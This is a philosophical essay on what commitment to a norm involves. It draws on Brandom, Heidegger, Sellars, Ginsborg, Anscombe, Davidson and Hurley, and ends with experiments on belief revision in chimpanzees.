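Bilgrami's committed person already understands criticism. In *The structure of desire and recognition*, Brandom (2007) reconstructs an argument from G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) to try to explain how such a person could exist. The argument begins with creatures that have desires but no commitments.

Iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others, but it cannot sort them wrongly. A hungry animal sorts things by eating some of them, and to eat something is to treat it as food. If what it eats does not relieve its hunger, it has treated as food something that is not food, and it may leave such things alone in future. What a thing is *for* the animal can therefore differ from what it really is, and the animal can learn from the difference. Brandom thinks we can explain all of this naturalistically.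 Hunger makes the animal eat, and it stops when it is no longer hungry.

A person also has a conception of herself. Brandom calls a being "essentially self-conscious" if what it takes itself to be is an essential part of what it is. Such a being can be wrong about itself, but its mistake is part of what it is. For example, a coward who thinks he is brave differs from a coward who knows he is a coward. Such a being changes itself when it changes its self-conception. Brandom therefore says essentially self-conscious beings have histories instead of natures.

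People believe many trivial things about themselves, so Brandom needs a way to pick out the essential ones. He argues that a person identifies with whatever she is willing to risk or sacrifice something for. The extreme example is the samurai, whose code required him to kill himself in a wide range of situations. According to Brandom, a man who refused when the time came would never have been a samurai, "but only an animal who sometimes aspired to be one". Most sacrifices are smaller, such as losing a job over a political principle, paying taxes to support one's community, or breaking a habit that conflicts with a new commitment.

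Brandom's verdict on the samurai conflicts with Bilgrami's account. A samurai who loses his nerve and is ashamed of it for the rest of his life seems to have failed as a samurai, which only a samurai can do. Perhaps the samurai code leaves no room for doing better next time, but promising does, and a person who breaks a promise that was hard to keep may have been committed to it all along.

Sacrifice isn't enough for commitment either. An addict may give up his job, his savings and his friends for heroin without being committed to using it. Brandom can exclude this case because he requires the sacrifice to serve a commitment, "something that goes beyond a mere desire". But then we need to know what a commitment is before we can say which sacrifices count. A person's sacrifices can show how much a commitment matters to her, but not what makes it a commitment.

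### Why other people are needed

Brandom's explanation of how commitment arises from desire depends on other people. Suppose one creature sees another eat an unfamiliar fruit and stop being hungry, and so becomes disposed to eat that fruit when hungry. The first creature does not feel the other's hunger, so that hunger cannot move it directly. Brandom says it treats the other as an authority on what is food, which he calls "simple recognition".

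A more advanced creature recognises others as able to recognise authorities too. If Ann recognises Ben in this way, she accepts his judgement about whom to recognise, so if Ben recognises Carla, Ann must recognise Carla too. The same reasoning applies when the person Ben recognises is Ann, so if Ann and Ben recognise each other, Ann must recognise herself. For Brandom, self-consciousness is recognising oneself in this way, as someone who can make commitments and be right or wrong, which makes it a social achievement and "not a kind of inner glow".

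In the fruit example, Brandom says the observer acquires "a second-order disposition", which changes what it is disposed to eat. But a disposition to acquire dispositions was not supposed to be enough for commitment, and a young animal that learns what to eat by watching its mother presumably has such a disposition. To treat its mother as an authority, and not just be influenced by her, the animal would have to regard her choice as correct or incorrect. Brandom does say that the recognised and the recognising creature can both assess a choice in this way, and that they may disagree. But their ability to make such assessments is what he set out to explain.

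The formal argument also falls short of Brandom's conclusion that mutual recognition is necessary for recognising oneself. It shows only that mutual recognition is sufficient, given that recognition is transitive (if Ann recognises Ben and Ben recognises Carol, then Ann recognises Carol). "At least as tall as" is also transitive, and everyone is at least as tall as herself, but the relation isn't mutual if Ben is shorter than Ann. Similarly, Ann might recognise herself without Ben's recognising her.

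Brandom also brings in other people because he thinks a creature can get the idea of a self only by recognising others. It is hard to see how anyone could learn to accept criticism if nobody had ever criticised her. But a lone castaway who learned this as a child can still blame herself for breaking a resolution. So people may need others to acquire the capacity for commitment, but not each time they use it.

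### Trying to be a carpenter

Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) also gives other people a large role, but it starts from what matters to a person. In *Normativity and Phenomenology in Husserl and Heidegger* (2013), Steven Crowell reads Heidegger as explaining how people can act in the light of norms, whereas animals act only in accord with them.

In the part of his book titled *Heidegger, Care, and Reason*, Crowell uses the example of making a birdhouse. A robot could make one by following a recipe, but a carpenter is trying to *be* a carpenter, and she holds herself to standards of success and failure that she may understand only vaguely. An artist or a demolition expert who did exactly the same things would be trying to be something different, so different standards would apply. An animal's life can also go well or badly, but Crowell thinks the animal does not hold itself to a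 measure of success.

This is why Crowell denies that a person must formulate a norm as a rule to act in light of it. In a passage quoted by Golob, Crowell says that a father may be unable to define what it means to be a father and still measure himself against it. The father can also discover that he was wrong about what a good father does, and then he has to change the rules he lives by. A list of rules also wouldn't explain why he holds himself to them. But he cannot make up the standard on his own. If what he did had nothing in common with what other people recognise as being a father, he would not count as trying to be one.

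Rousse, in *Heidegger, Sociality, and Human Agency*, uses the same idea against Korsgaard. A teacher relates to herself *as* a teacher by dealing properly with chalk, students and grades, without having to observe herself first. On Heidegger's view, people step back and reflect when this skilful activity breaks down. Rousse concludes that Korsgaard has mistaken a special case for the normal one. The complaint is fair as a point about how often people reflect, but Korsgaard can reply that her argument requires only the capacity to reflect.

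### When norms lose their hold

Levine (2025), in *Heidegger on Anxiety and Normative Practice*, describes an amateur carpenter making bedroom furniture for her daughter. She hammers to make a nightstand, makes the nightstand to furnish the bedroom, and does all this for the sake of being a devoted parent with a hobby. In what Heidegger calls anxiety, this entire chain stops mattering to her. According to *Heidegger, Care, and Reason*, a person in this state still registers the demands of her situation, but her reasons become more like facts that she can note without being moved by them.

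Crowell takes this breakdown to show that the norms had bound the carpenter because it mattered to her to be that kind of parent and carpenter. When she realises this, she can take responsibility for being bound by them. On Levine's account of Crowell and others who share this reading, she is then prepared to justify her standards to herself and other people, and to reconsider what they should be.

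The example is persuasive about what it takes for a norm to motivate someone, but not about what makes a norm binding. A parent with severe depression may stop caring whether her daughter has a bed, but she still ought to provide one. Likewise, Ann is entitled to her book even if the borrower no longer cares about promises. So commitment to a norm may involve caring, even if being bound by it does not.

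### Pippin's challenge

Robert Pippin, a leading interpreter of Hegel, argued in 1997 that Heidegger could not explain how people act in the light of norms. Heidegger rejects the view that they do so by following rules, so Pippin asked what gives a person enough distance from a norm to alter or reject it. He knew that anxiety was supposed to provide this distance, but feared it would leave her to choose without any reason.

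On Crowell's reading of Heidegger, the carpenter discovers in anxiety that she is not identical with her role, and this lets her question its norms. Batho (2021), in *Guidance for Mortals*, argues that this answer to Pippin "fails as a defense of Heidegger" and offers a different reading. Levine objects that if no way of life matters to the carpenter while she is anxious, going back to her old one is as arbitrary as taking up another. Crowell denies that she faces such a choice, because she decides who to be only while already trying to be someone. Levine thinks she does, since she has one life and must work out what would count as living it well.

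These objections weaken the idea that breakdown can show a person which norms to accept. They do less to weaken the claim that norms have a hold on her only if something matters to her, because that claim could be true even if her most basic concerns were arbitrary.

Golob separates two questions that are easily confused: how people who respond to norms differ from trained animals, and how people can criticise the norms they already respond to. Heidegger's examples of conformists include academics who repeat one another's ideas at conferences. These academics offer arguments and draw inferences, so they act in the light of norms, however uncritically. The same is true of the recruit who never questions his orders. This counts against Crowell's earlier claim that a conformist "cannot really be distinguished from the carpenter ant". If Golob is right, someone can be committed to a norm without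 any critical distance from it.

Golob thinks that Heidegger needs Kant's help with the question about animals. Kant considered an ox whose stall has a door. The ox sees the door and would behave differently without it, but it does not recognise the door as a feature that other stalls, and things other than stalls, could also have. A person who recognises something as a door accepts what follows, such as that it takes up space, and must think again if it turns out not to. Similarly, the carpenter could not use her hammer to make furniture without assuming that it will stay rigid when it hits the wood.

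Someone who takes on commitments in this way is self-conscious in the thin sense that she is the one who has to keep her thoughts consistent. Golob distinguishes this "normative condition" from the mental state of explicit reflection. Heidegger can deny that people usually reflect and still accept that they are self-conscious in the thin sense.

### Giving a damn

Crowell describes his account of trying to be something as deeply indebted to the philosopher John Haugeland. In a 1979 essay on understanding language, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. The robot that follows a recipe for a birdhouse, for example, may build an excellent one, but it has no stake in the result.

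Haugeland's remark is plausible about the programs of the 1970s, but to apply it to other systems we need to know what giving a damn involves. It might be a feeling, which only a being with experiences could have. Or it might be holding oneself to a standard, by rejecting work that falls short and making some sacrifices to get it right. Whether a machine does that depends at least partly on how it behaves.

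### Four criteria of commitment

Together, these accounts yield four criteria for commitment to a norm, which the borrower can illustrate:

- **Recognising failure as one's own.** When she finds that she left the book at the wrong house, she takes this to be her mistake, not just bad luck for Ann.
- **Accepting criticism.** She treats Ann's complaint as fair and tries to do better.
- **Holding to the norm at a cost.** She gives up her Friday evening to fetch the book and return it.
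- **Answering to others.** If Ann asks why the book is late, she owes Ann an explanation and is prepared to give one.

Three of the criteria require self-consciousness. The woman who found the note about Ann's book could not recognise the failure as hers, accept Ann's criticism or answer for the delay until she realised that she was the borrower. Making a sacrifice does not require self-consciousness, since a bird may risk its life to defend its nest.

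None of the four mentions phenomenal consciousness. Bilgrami requires people to have beliefs about their own beliefs and desires, and Brandom requires them to have a certain standing among others, but neither says that having these must feel like anything. Crowell and Haugeland come closest to requiring experience, because they hold that things must matter to a committed being, and Crowell's evidence for this comes from a mood. They would need a further argument to show that nothing could matter to a being without experiences.

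## Whether a norm must be in mind to guide action

When the borrower goes to fetch Ann's book from the wrong house, she probably has her promise in mind. The father in Crowell's example holds himself to a standard he could not put into words. Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher whose work Brandom builds on, argued that some norms must govern what people do even when people don't have them in mind, because otherwise nobody could learn to speak.

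### Sellars's regress

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars starts from a thesis that sounds like common sense and derives an absurdity from it:

1. Learning to use a language is learning to obey its rules.
2. A rule that tells people to do something is a sentence containing an expression for that thing.
3. So a rule for using a word is a sentence containing an expression for that word, and it belongs to a language for talking about the first language.
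4. So nobody can learn to obey the rules of a language without already being able to use this further language.
5. By the same reasoning, learning the further language requires yet another, and so on without end.
6. Nobody could learn infinitely many languages in order to learn one, so the thesis is false.

The argument depends on what "obey" means. For Sellars, to obey a rule is to do what it demands with the intention of doing so, so the learner must have the rule in mind. A child who could understand the rule "say 'red' when someone shows you something red" would already be able to talk. An English speaker can learn Latin from rules written in English, but a child learning her first words has no other language in which to understand the rules.

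Replacing "obey" with "conform to" avoids the regress, since conforming requires no understanding, but conforming to the rules of a game is not enough to play it. Suppose two people who have never heard of chess push the pieces around a board for fun, and every move happens to be legal. They have conformed to the rules of chess without playing it. Neither has attacked a queen or defended a king, since neither moved a piece because of its position in a game. Likewise, someone whose noises merely happened to fit the rules of English would not have said anything.

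Sellars considers a compromise in which the learner does not obey formulated rules, but becomes aware of what the game demands and permits, and moves accordingly. He objects that being aware of a demand *as* a demand takes more than a vague unease before making the wrong move. The learner would have to grasp that the game requires something, and what it requires, and for this she needs concepts. In Sellars's view, having a concept is being able to use something like a word correctly. She would therefore need to have mastered one language game in order to learn another, and the regress starts again.

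### The dance of the bees

Sellars's solution is that behaviour can occur because of a pattern even when no one is following a rule. A honeybee that has found clover returns to the hive and makes a series of turns and wiggles, which direct other bees to the food. Some of her ancestors happened to have nervous systems that produced movements in this pattern. The pattern helped their colonies find food, so these nervous systems spread. Each wiggle therefore occurs because of its part in the whole dance, though the bee doesn't intend to perform a dance or think of the whole.

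Sellars calls this pattern-governed behaviour. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, quotes Sellars's later definition, on which behaviour exhibits a pattern because something has "selectively reinforced" the tendency to produce it, not because of an intention to produce the pattern. A falling body's steady acceleration does not qualify, because nothing selected it. For a child, parents do much of the selecting. They respond with pleasure when she says "red" on seeing a tomato and correct her when she says it on seeing a cucumber. The definition does not require parents or nature to do the selecting, so machine training might also produce such patterns.

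Akagi explains that Sellars also distinguishes two kinds of rule. Rules of action are about what agents ought to do, such as "if you have made a promise, keep it", and people satisfy them by acting because of the rule. Rules of criticism are about how things ought to be, such as "clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour". A clock can satisfy this rule even though it can't follow rules. The child's early speech is correct or incorrect by rules of criticism, and her parents follow rules of action when they try to make it correct. Once she has learned words such as "ought" and "wrong" in the same way, she can start to correct herself.

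This explains how someone could start to speak without first understanding rules. It is less clear what turns a trained response into a move in a game. Gauker (2025) complains in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching* that Sellars neither clearly explains these moves nor provides a basis for evaluating them. The bee's dance has a standard of success, since a bad dance sends the others to the wrong field, but the bee does not hold herself to it. Pattern-governed behaviour therefore lies between conforming to a norm by accident and acting with the norm in mind.

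### Committing oneself correctly

The regress is also a problem for the strong thesis. Committing oneself seems to be an action, and one that a person can perform correctly or incorrectly. The borrower might promise to return a book she has already lent to someone else, or commit to the wrong Friday because she misread the calendar. If every action requires a self-conscious commitment, and committing oneself is an action, then she could never make a first commitment, because she would have to make another one before it.

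A defender of the strong thesis can answer this objection by denying that commitment is a separate act that precedes the action. Otherwise, she must admit that people do some things correctly or incorrectly without first committing themselves. The objection threatens the weaker thesis less, because that thesis allows that children and animals act before they act in the light of norms. But its defenders must still explain how anyone first comes to take a norm to require something.

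### Adopting the norms that bind us

A second puzzle, the paradox of self-legislation, concerns how norms bind people. Some Kantians hold that a norm has authority over me only if I have adopted it. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, asks whether other norms govern the adoption. If none do, my decision is arbitrary. If some do, I can ask whether I adopted those norms too. Unless this goes on forever, I must eventually reach a norm that binds me although I never adopted it, and then adoption is not the source of all authority.

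Korsgaard replies that people have to legislate for themselves because they have to act, and cannot act without a principle. She adds that anyone who values herself in a particular role, such as a sister or a philosopher, is committed to valuing herself as a rational agent. O'Shea objects that this requires her to have some roles but does not determine which. Morality rules some roles out, but many of life's choices are among roles it permits, such as being a student of German or a hip-hop fan. Korsgaard demands that reflection continue until it would be "impossible, unnecessary, or incoherent" to ask why again, but it is coherent to ask why one should go on studying German.

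This objection has little force for small choices. O'Shea grants that wanting to read W. G. Sebald on a train is probably reason enough to read him. The objection has more force when someone asks whether she is the sort of person she ought to be. Sharon Street, who thinks that all reasons depend on the judgements a person happens to make, accepts that only consistency constrains the answer. Korsgaard cannot accept this, because she wants some values to be binding on everyone.

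Kant may not face the paradox. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, argue that he never clearly claims that we give ourselves the supreme principle of morality. On their reading, he tells people to act *as if* they were making particular moral laws, such as the law against lying, through their maxims. The supreme principle that requires this belongs to practical reason, and nothing more fundamental makes it binding. They also point out that if an act of will could create moral obligation, a second act could presumably abolish it.

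Promises show how people can take on an obligation without creating the norm behind it. The borrower was obliged to return the book by Friday only because she chose to promise. But she did not choose to make promises binding, and she cannot release herself by changing her mind, though Ann can release her. The paradox is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks that all norms get their authority from being adopted. Self-conscious commitment requires only that a person be bound by a norm and be aware of it, which is possible even if she did not make the norm.

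### Norms in practice before norms in words

Brandom replies to both puzzles in *Making It Explicit* (1994) by denying that norms begin as rules that somebody states or adopts. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that no rule settles its own application. If a hiker needed a rule for reading a signpost, she would need another rule for applying the first. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation". Brandom takes him to mean that norms are implicit in practices before anyone makes them explicit. McCullagh disputes this reading of Wittgenstein, but Brandom's proposal could be right even if the reading is wrong.

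There is good evidence that practices can come before stated rules. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, points out that people played soccer before anyone wrote a rulebook for it, and that grammarians describe rules that speakers already follow. He also cites the chess champion in Stefan Zweig's story *The Royal Game*, who learns chess by watching two people play in silence. Learning rugby also takes bodily skill, which nobody could get from a rulebook. Huemer adds that people who share a practice continually adjust their behaviour to one another's, which is how a language can change without losing its rules.

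Brandom still has to say what makes a practice more than a regularity. Any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities. If a child has counted by twos up to 40, the behaviour fits the rule "add two", but it also fits the rule "add two up to 40, then add three". Brandom therefore appeals to how people treat one another's behaviour. In his example, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they display a leaf from a certain tree, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. They treat entering without a leaf as wrong even if they have no words for the rule.

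But the others can also make mistakes, for instance by beating a woman who did show the right leaf. Whether they have punished her correctly is again a question about norms, as Brandom accepts. He thinks we can explain explicit rules by norms implicit in practice, but cannot explain norms in wholly non-normative terms. This answers the paradox of self-legislation, because a child is born into practices that bind her before she adopts anything, but it does not explain how the first such practice arose. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the chapter in which Brandom makes this case one of the most unsatisfactory in his book.

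### What comes after 40

Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, looks for the origin of normativity in the individual learner. She describes a child who has learned to count by twos by listening to other people. The child reaches 40 and says "42", though she has never heard the series go that far. If someone asks whether she should have said "43", she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. She may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", so she cannot be justifying her answer by the rule "add two". Yet she takes "42" to be the right thing to say after the numbers she has already said. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness "primitive normativity" because it does not depend on a rule that the child already recognises.

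A parrot that learned to say "green" from objects that were all green, opaque and inedible will still say "green" when it sees a green apple, because it has an inborn tendency to generalise by colour. Ginsborg thinks that training and inborn tendencies also explain why the child says "42". But unlike the parrot, the child also takes her answer to be appropriate.

Ginsborg uses this idea to answer a sceptical puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quaddition":

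- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

When someone asks for 68 plus 57, you say "125". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant quus, a different function, so to be consistent you should say "5". All your earlier answers fit both hypotheses. You may well have been disposed to say "125", but a disposition determines what you will say, not what you ought to say. Kripke assumes that you must establish what you meant before you can be confident of your answer. Ginsborg reverses this order, arguing that you may take "125" to fit your earlier answers without first identifying a rule, just as the child takes "42" to fit hers. On her account, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give such answers while taking them to be appropriate in this way. Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*,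 critically discusses whether this account escapes Kripke's sceptic.

Ginsborg admits that she cannot rule out other descriptions of the child, who may merely look forward to an adult's approval or may grasp the rule without being able to state it. But if the child already grasped the rule, counting by twos could not be how she came to grasp it, and if she were merely like the parrot, it is hard to see how counting would help her grasp it. A representation of the rule in her brain to which she had no access might produce her answer, but it could not be her ground for thinking the answer right.

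If this is correct, the regress stops where Sellars thought it started again, because the child is aware that something is appropriate before she has the concepts he thought she would need. I find Ginsborg's description of the child plausible, but it does not show that the child acts in the light of a norm. On Ginsborg's own account, the child takes "42" to be appropriate because she is disposed to say it, not the other way round. Her sense of appropriateness may guide what she does next, such as rejecting "43", but it did not produce her answer.

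### Experts who do not stop to think

Adults who have mastered the rules may not have them in mind either. In 2005 Hubert Dreyfus, an American reader of Heidegger, argued against John McDowell's view that concepts and reasons pervade human action. Dreyfus thought experts respond directly to what a situation calls for. He and his brother Stuart had asked the chess master Julio Kaplan to play very fast chess while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums should have left him little attention for working out his moves.

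Dreyfus also discussed Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player for the New York Yankees who became unable to make easy throws to first base. Knoblauch could still make hard throws when he had no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that thinking about what one is doing disrupts expert action and so cannot guide it.

McDowell replied that acting for a reason does not require stepping back to think about the reason. A walker who comes to a signpost may turn right without pausing. If asked why, she can answer that the sign points that way, although she gave it no thought at the time. Similarly, Knoblauch threw badly when he attended to the mechanics of his arm, but when he threw well, he still knew that he was throwing to first base to get the runner out. This seems right, and the chess experiment does not count against it. Kaplan could play without deliberating, but nothing suggests that he did not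 know he was playing chess or trying to win.

The walker's answer would be worthless, however, if she made it up on the spot. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about its quality, and none mentioned its position. People can thus be wrong about what influenced them. But the shoppers knew they were trying to pick the best pair, and people can know their aim without knowing everything that influences their choices.

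Habit is a harder case. William James wrote of absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off their clothes, and end up in bed. Such a man knows he is undressing and thinks it is for dinner. As he climbs into bed, he may not realise what he is doing. He still acts in the thin sense of doing something himself, rather than having it happen to him, since he pulls back the covers and lies down in the right place. But he does not act in the light of a norm, or even of the end he had when he came upstairs.

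### When judgement or ownership fails

In weakness of will, a person has a norm in mind and acts against it. Davidson's example is a man who has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush his teeth is too strong for him, and he gets up intentionally, knowing what he is doing and why. So a person's overall judgement about what to do need not guide her, even when she has it clearly in mind. Nor does weakness of will have to involve acting on appetite against principle, since this man follows an old rule against his considered judgement.

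Anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow brain damage, separates purposeful movement from the person's own action more drastically. The patient's hand makes well-coordinated movements that the patient does not intend and may try to stop. Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues described a woman at dinner who watched in dismay as her left hand picked up some fish bones and put them in her mouth. The movement reached its goal, but most people would agree with her that it was not something *she* did.

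The case shows that goal-directed movement is not enough for action, but not whether the missing ingredient is self-consciousness or the unity of the creature that moves. The woman does not know the movement as her own doing, which seems to support the strong thesis. But she also lacks the unity of a cat reaching for a fish, where the whole cat is after the fish. Her hand is working against the rest of her, and she may have to hold it down with the other one.

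Other disorders make it harder to rely on what patients say. Some people with schizophrenia report that an outside force controls their movements, even when they pick up the pen they meant to pick up. They may still have acted, even though they feel they were not in control. The French neurologist François Lhermitte found that some patients with frontal lobe damage would use whatever objects he put in front of them, and might put on a second pair of glasses over the first. Some said they had thought they were supposed to use the objects, but the damage to their brains may explain their behaviour better than the norm they cited.

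### Knowing what one is doing

Defenders of the strong thesis can accept most of these cases. The objections assume that self-conscious action involves two things, a movement and a thought about it. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a kind of self-knowledge that belongs to the action itself. A man is moving his arm up and down to operate a pump that fills a house's water tank. The water is poisoned, so he is also poisoning the people inside. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping, and if she asks why he is pumping, he says he is filling the tank. His answers give the order of means and ends in what he is doing. If he did not know the water was poisoned, he would reject the question "Why are you poisoning them?", and his action would not be intentional under that description.

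He does not have to watch himself to give these answers. Anscombe contrasts such knowledge with an observer's by describing a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he has done. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. An agent's knowledge of what he is doing is like the shopping list, because it sets the standard his action has to meet.

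Sebastian Rödl, a German philosopher, develops the idea in *Self-Consciousness* (2007). When I cross the road to buy bread, my crossing for that reason consists partly in my understanding that I am doing so. This understanding is not a report on a process that would go on unchanged without it. It is neither an observation I make after crossing nor a commitment I make beforehand.

This is the best answer to the regress about commitment, because if committing myself is not a separate act, no earlier commitment has to govern it. It also fits the cases of Kaplan at the chessboard and the man who gets up to brush his teeth, since both know what they are doing and what for. We still need something like Sellars's patterns, because a child has to acquire the concepts in which she understands her actions, and she cannot acquire them by acting on an understanding she does not yet have.

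It also does not establish the strong thesis, which is about all action. The man who absent-mindedly gets into bed lacks this knowledge, as does someone drumming her fingers without noticing. Rödl's account concerns actions that a person explains by saying "I", and extending it to everything anyone does would take a further argument. Anscombe herself allowed that animals can have intentions, though they cannot express them.

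### Ten carbon copies

Davidson described a case in which a person seems to act intentionally without knowing what he is doing. A man writes on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, which transfer the pressure of his pen to the pages below. He presses hard to make ten legible copies, but he doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom page and cannot tell as he writes. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally, even though he did not know while writing that he was making ten.

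The American philosopher Michael Thompson replies on Anscombe's behalf that a person can be doing something before she has succeeded. She can be baking a cake even if the first attempt burns and she has to start again. If the man means to check the copies and write out any that are missing, he is making ten copies throughout, and he knows it. If he has only one try and leaves the rest to luck, succeeding would be like winning a lottery, which nobody does intentionally.

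Some versions of the example fit none of these descriptions. Suppose the man has one try and no chance to check, but he is practised and gets all ten copies about half the time. His success depends on skill, unlike a lottery win, so it seems wrong to deny that he made the copies intentionally. Yet he had no more reason to believe that he was succeeding than that he was failing. I think this version refutes the claim that a person who does something intentionally must know she is doing it.

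The case of the man trying to make ten copies is consistent with a more modest claim, which Davidson also accepted, that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing under some description. The man knows that he is writing and pressing hard in order to make ten copies. If the tenth page turns out blank, he will see that he has failed. But he need not think that he *ought* to make the copies. A blackmailer copying a stolen letter knows what he is doing and why just as well as a clerk who copies a contract because it is his duty.

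## Animals and single cells as agents without self-consciousness

The blackmailer copying his stolen letter knows what he is doing, even if he thinks of no norm as requiring it. A defender of the strong thesis could instead treat this knowledge as what distinguishes action. But many animals pursue food, mates and shelter, and single cells pursue food, with no sign that they describe to themselves what they are doing.

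### Trying another way

Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without being able to conceptualise them. Having concepts, in her demanding sense, means being able to take a thought apart and reuse the pieces. Someone who has the concepts in "the cup is full" can also think that the bath is full or wonder whether every cup is. An animal may not be able to reuse its reasons in this way. A dog might be good at getting round a fence to reach a ball but unable to solve a problem with the same structure that involves no fence or ball. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

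Hurley's argument rests on what animals do when an attempt fails. An animal that wants food and finds one path blocked can try another, and on a different day it can use the first path to get to water. Because the animal can combine ends and means in different ways, no fixed link between a stimulus and a response will explain what it does. We have to mention what it wants and what it perceives, and we can then understand some of its behaviour as a mistake, such as going back to a path it has just found blocked. Hurley concludes that the animal has reasons that make some actions appropriate from its own point of view, although it cannot generalize from them.

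Experimenters can test whether an animal does something as a means to an end by changing what the action leads to. An animal that regularly gets food in a certain place will start to salivate there. If salivating is then made to cancel the food, the animal salivates anyway, so it cannot be salivating in order to get the food. Heyes and Dickinson, two psychologists whom Hurley cites, hold that a response is not an intentional action if it doesn't adjust to changes in its consequences. Korsgaard found it hard to explain how an animal's action differs from a reaction like salivating, and this criterion gives an answer that experimenters can check. Surprisingly, approaching food can also fail the test, because animals will keep approaching the place where food used to arrive even when approaching makes the food disappear. A cat that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin may therefore not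 be running in order to get food.

Hurley argues that a reason can be an animal's own even if the animal is unaware of it, because people also act for unconscious reasons. A man who keeps postponing a medical appointment because he dreads the result may sincerely believe that he is too busy, but the dread is still his reason. Hurley asks why we should demand more of animals. A Kantian could again appeal to an unused capacity, here the man's capacity to recognise his dread and question it. That reply does not affect Hurley's positive argument, which is that the reason is the animal's own because its ends, perceptions and mistakes fit together, whether or not the animal could ever reflect on them.

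Hurley thinks that perceiving animals have a thin kind of self-consciousness. When an animal turns its head to the right, it expects a stationary object to move left in its view, and if the object stays in the same place in its view, the animal sees it as moving. The animal tracks which changes depend on its own movements and which do not, and it needs no general concept of itself to do this. But a defender of the strong thesis cannot count cats as agents on this basis, because tracking one's own head movements requires much less than being aware of oneself as bound by a norm.

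### Chimpanzees and the stone in the box

Chimpanzees may come closer. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues examined whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes. The chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one box and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and chose again. In one experiment, the strong clue was a view into the box through a glass pane, and the weak clue was a rattle when the box was shaken. In another, the rattle was the strong clue, and the weak clue was a trail of food leading to the box. An animal that always trusted its eyes over its ears would have done well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

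The chimpanzees did well in both experiments. ESPP's *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk on this research, reports that the 15 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other). If the order of the clues made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large less than one time in a thousand.

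Two more experiments tested for subtler sensitivity to evidence. In the first, one box had a strong clue that it held food, another had a weak clue and a third had none. The experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, so the chimpanzee had to remember the weak clue to choose well between the other two. In the second, the chimpanzee heard a sound from one box and saw into another, then heard a further sound from the first box. Sometimes this was food dropping in, which was new evidence, and sometimes it was only the box being shaken again. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, the animals' revised choices almost always matched the predictions of a model of rational choice.

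The last experiment bears most directly on self-consciousness, because it undermined the evidence for one box without adding evidence for the other. According to the data published with *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, the chimpanzee began with weak evidence for one box and stronger evidence for the other, and it chose the box with the stronger evidence. In the visual version, that evidence was a blurry view of food through glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, which explained away the view, or a clear screen, which did not. In the version with sounds, the box had rattled, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which would account for the rattle, or a leaf, which would not.

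The 22 chimpanzees in this test switched to the other box significantly more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). Whether they saw or heard the clue made no detectable difference. The researchers also ran trials in which the animals saw the picture or the stone without any earlier clue, to check whether they were just avoiding boxes associated with such things.

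Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* describes this experiment as a test of whether chimpanzees are aware of the reasons for their beliefs. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it is "very hard to explain the chimps' behavior without appealing to some notion of reflection". There is also a philosophical argument for this view. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* describes someone who thinks there are tomatoes in the pantry, looks, finds none, and changes her mind without thinking about her evidence. Evidence that one's evidence is misleading seems different. The stone shows that the rattle was a bad guide, not that the food is in the other box, and it may seem that only a creature that thinks about its evidence could understand that.

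But a chimpanzee could get the right answer by thinking only about boxes. At first it thinks food made the rattle. When it sees the stone, it thinks the stone did, so it no longer has any sign of food in this box, but there is still a trail leading to the other. None of these thoughts is about evidence or about what the chimpanzee itself believes. This also explains the leaf result, because a chimpanzee that knows a leaf wouldn't rattle has no reason to change its mind on seeing one. The experiment is strong evidence that chimpanzees remember what a choice depended on and understand what causes what, but it does not show that they are aware of a reason as a reason.

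Some other findings make reflection a little more plausible. In a study summarized by UM6P, a Moroccan university, great apes formed a belief about which of two rewards was greater and then saw evidence against it. They stopped to recheck their original evidence before deciding. This rechecking is at least directed at the evidence, although a feeling of uncertainty might prompt it without any thought about reasons. ESPP also reports that chimpanzees changed their choice more often when a competitor had evidence and they had none than when they had evidence and the competitor had none. This effect was only just significant (p = .043), and even taken at face value, it is a response to what another animal knows. Neither animal asks the other to explain its choice, and Hanna Schleihauf, who led the research, suspects that human rationality differs in this respect: "We give and ask for reasons."

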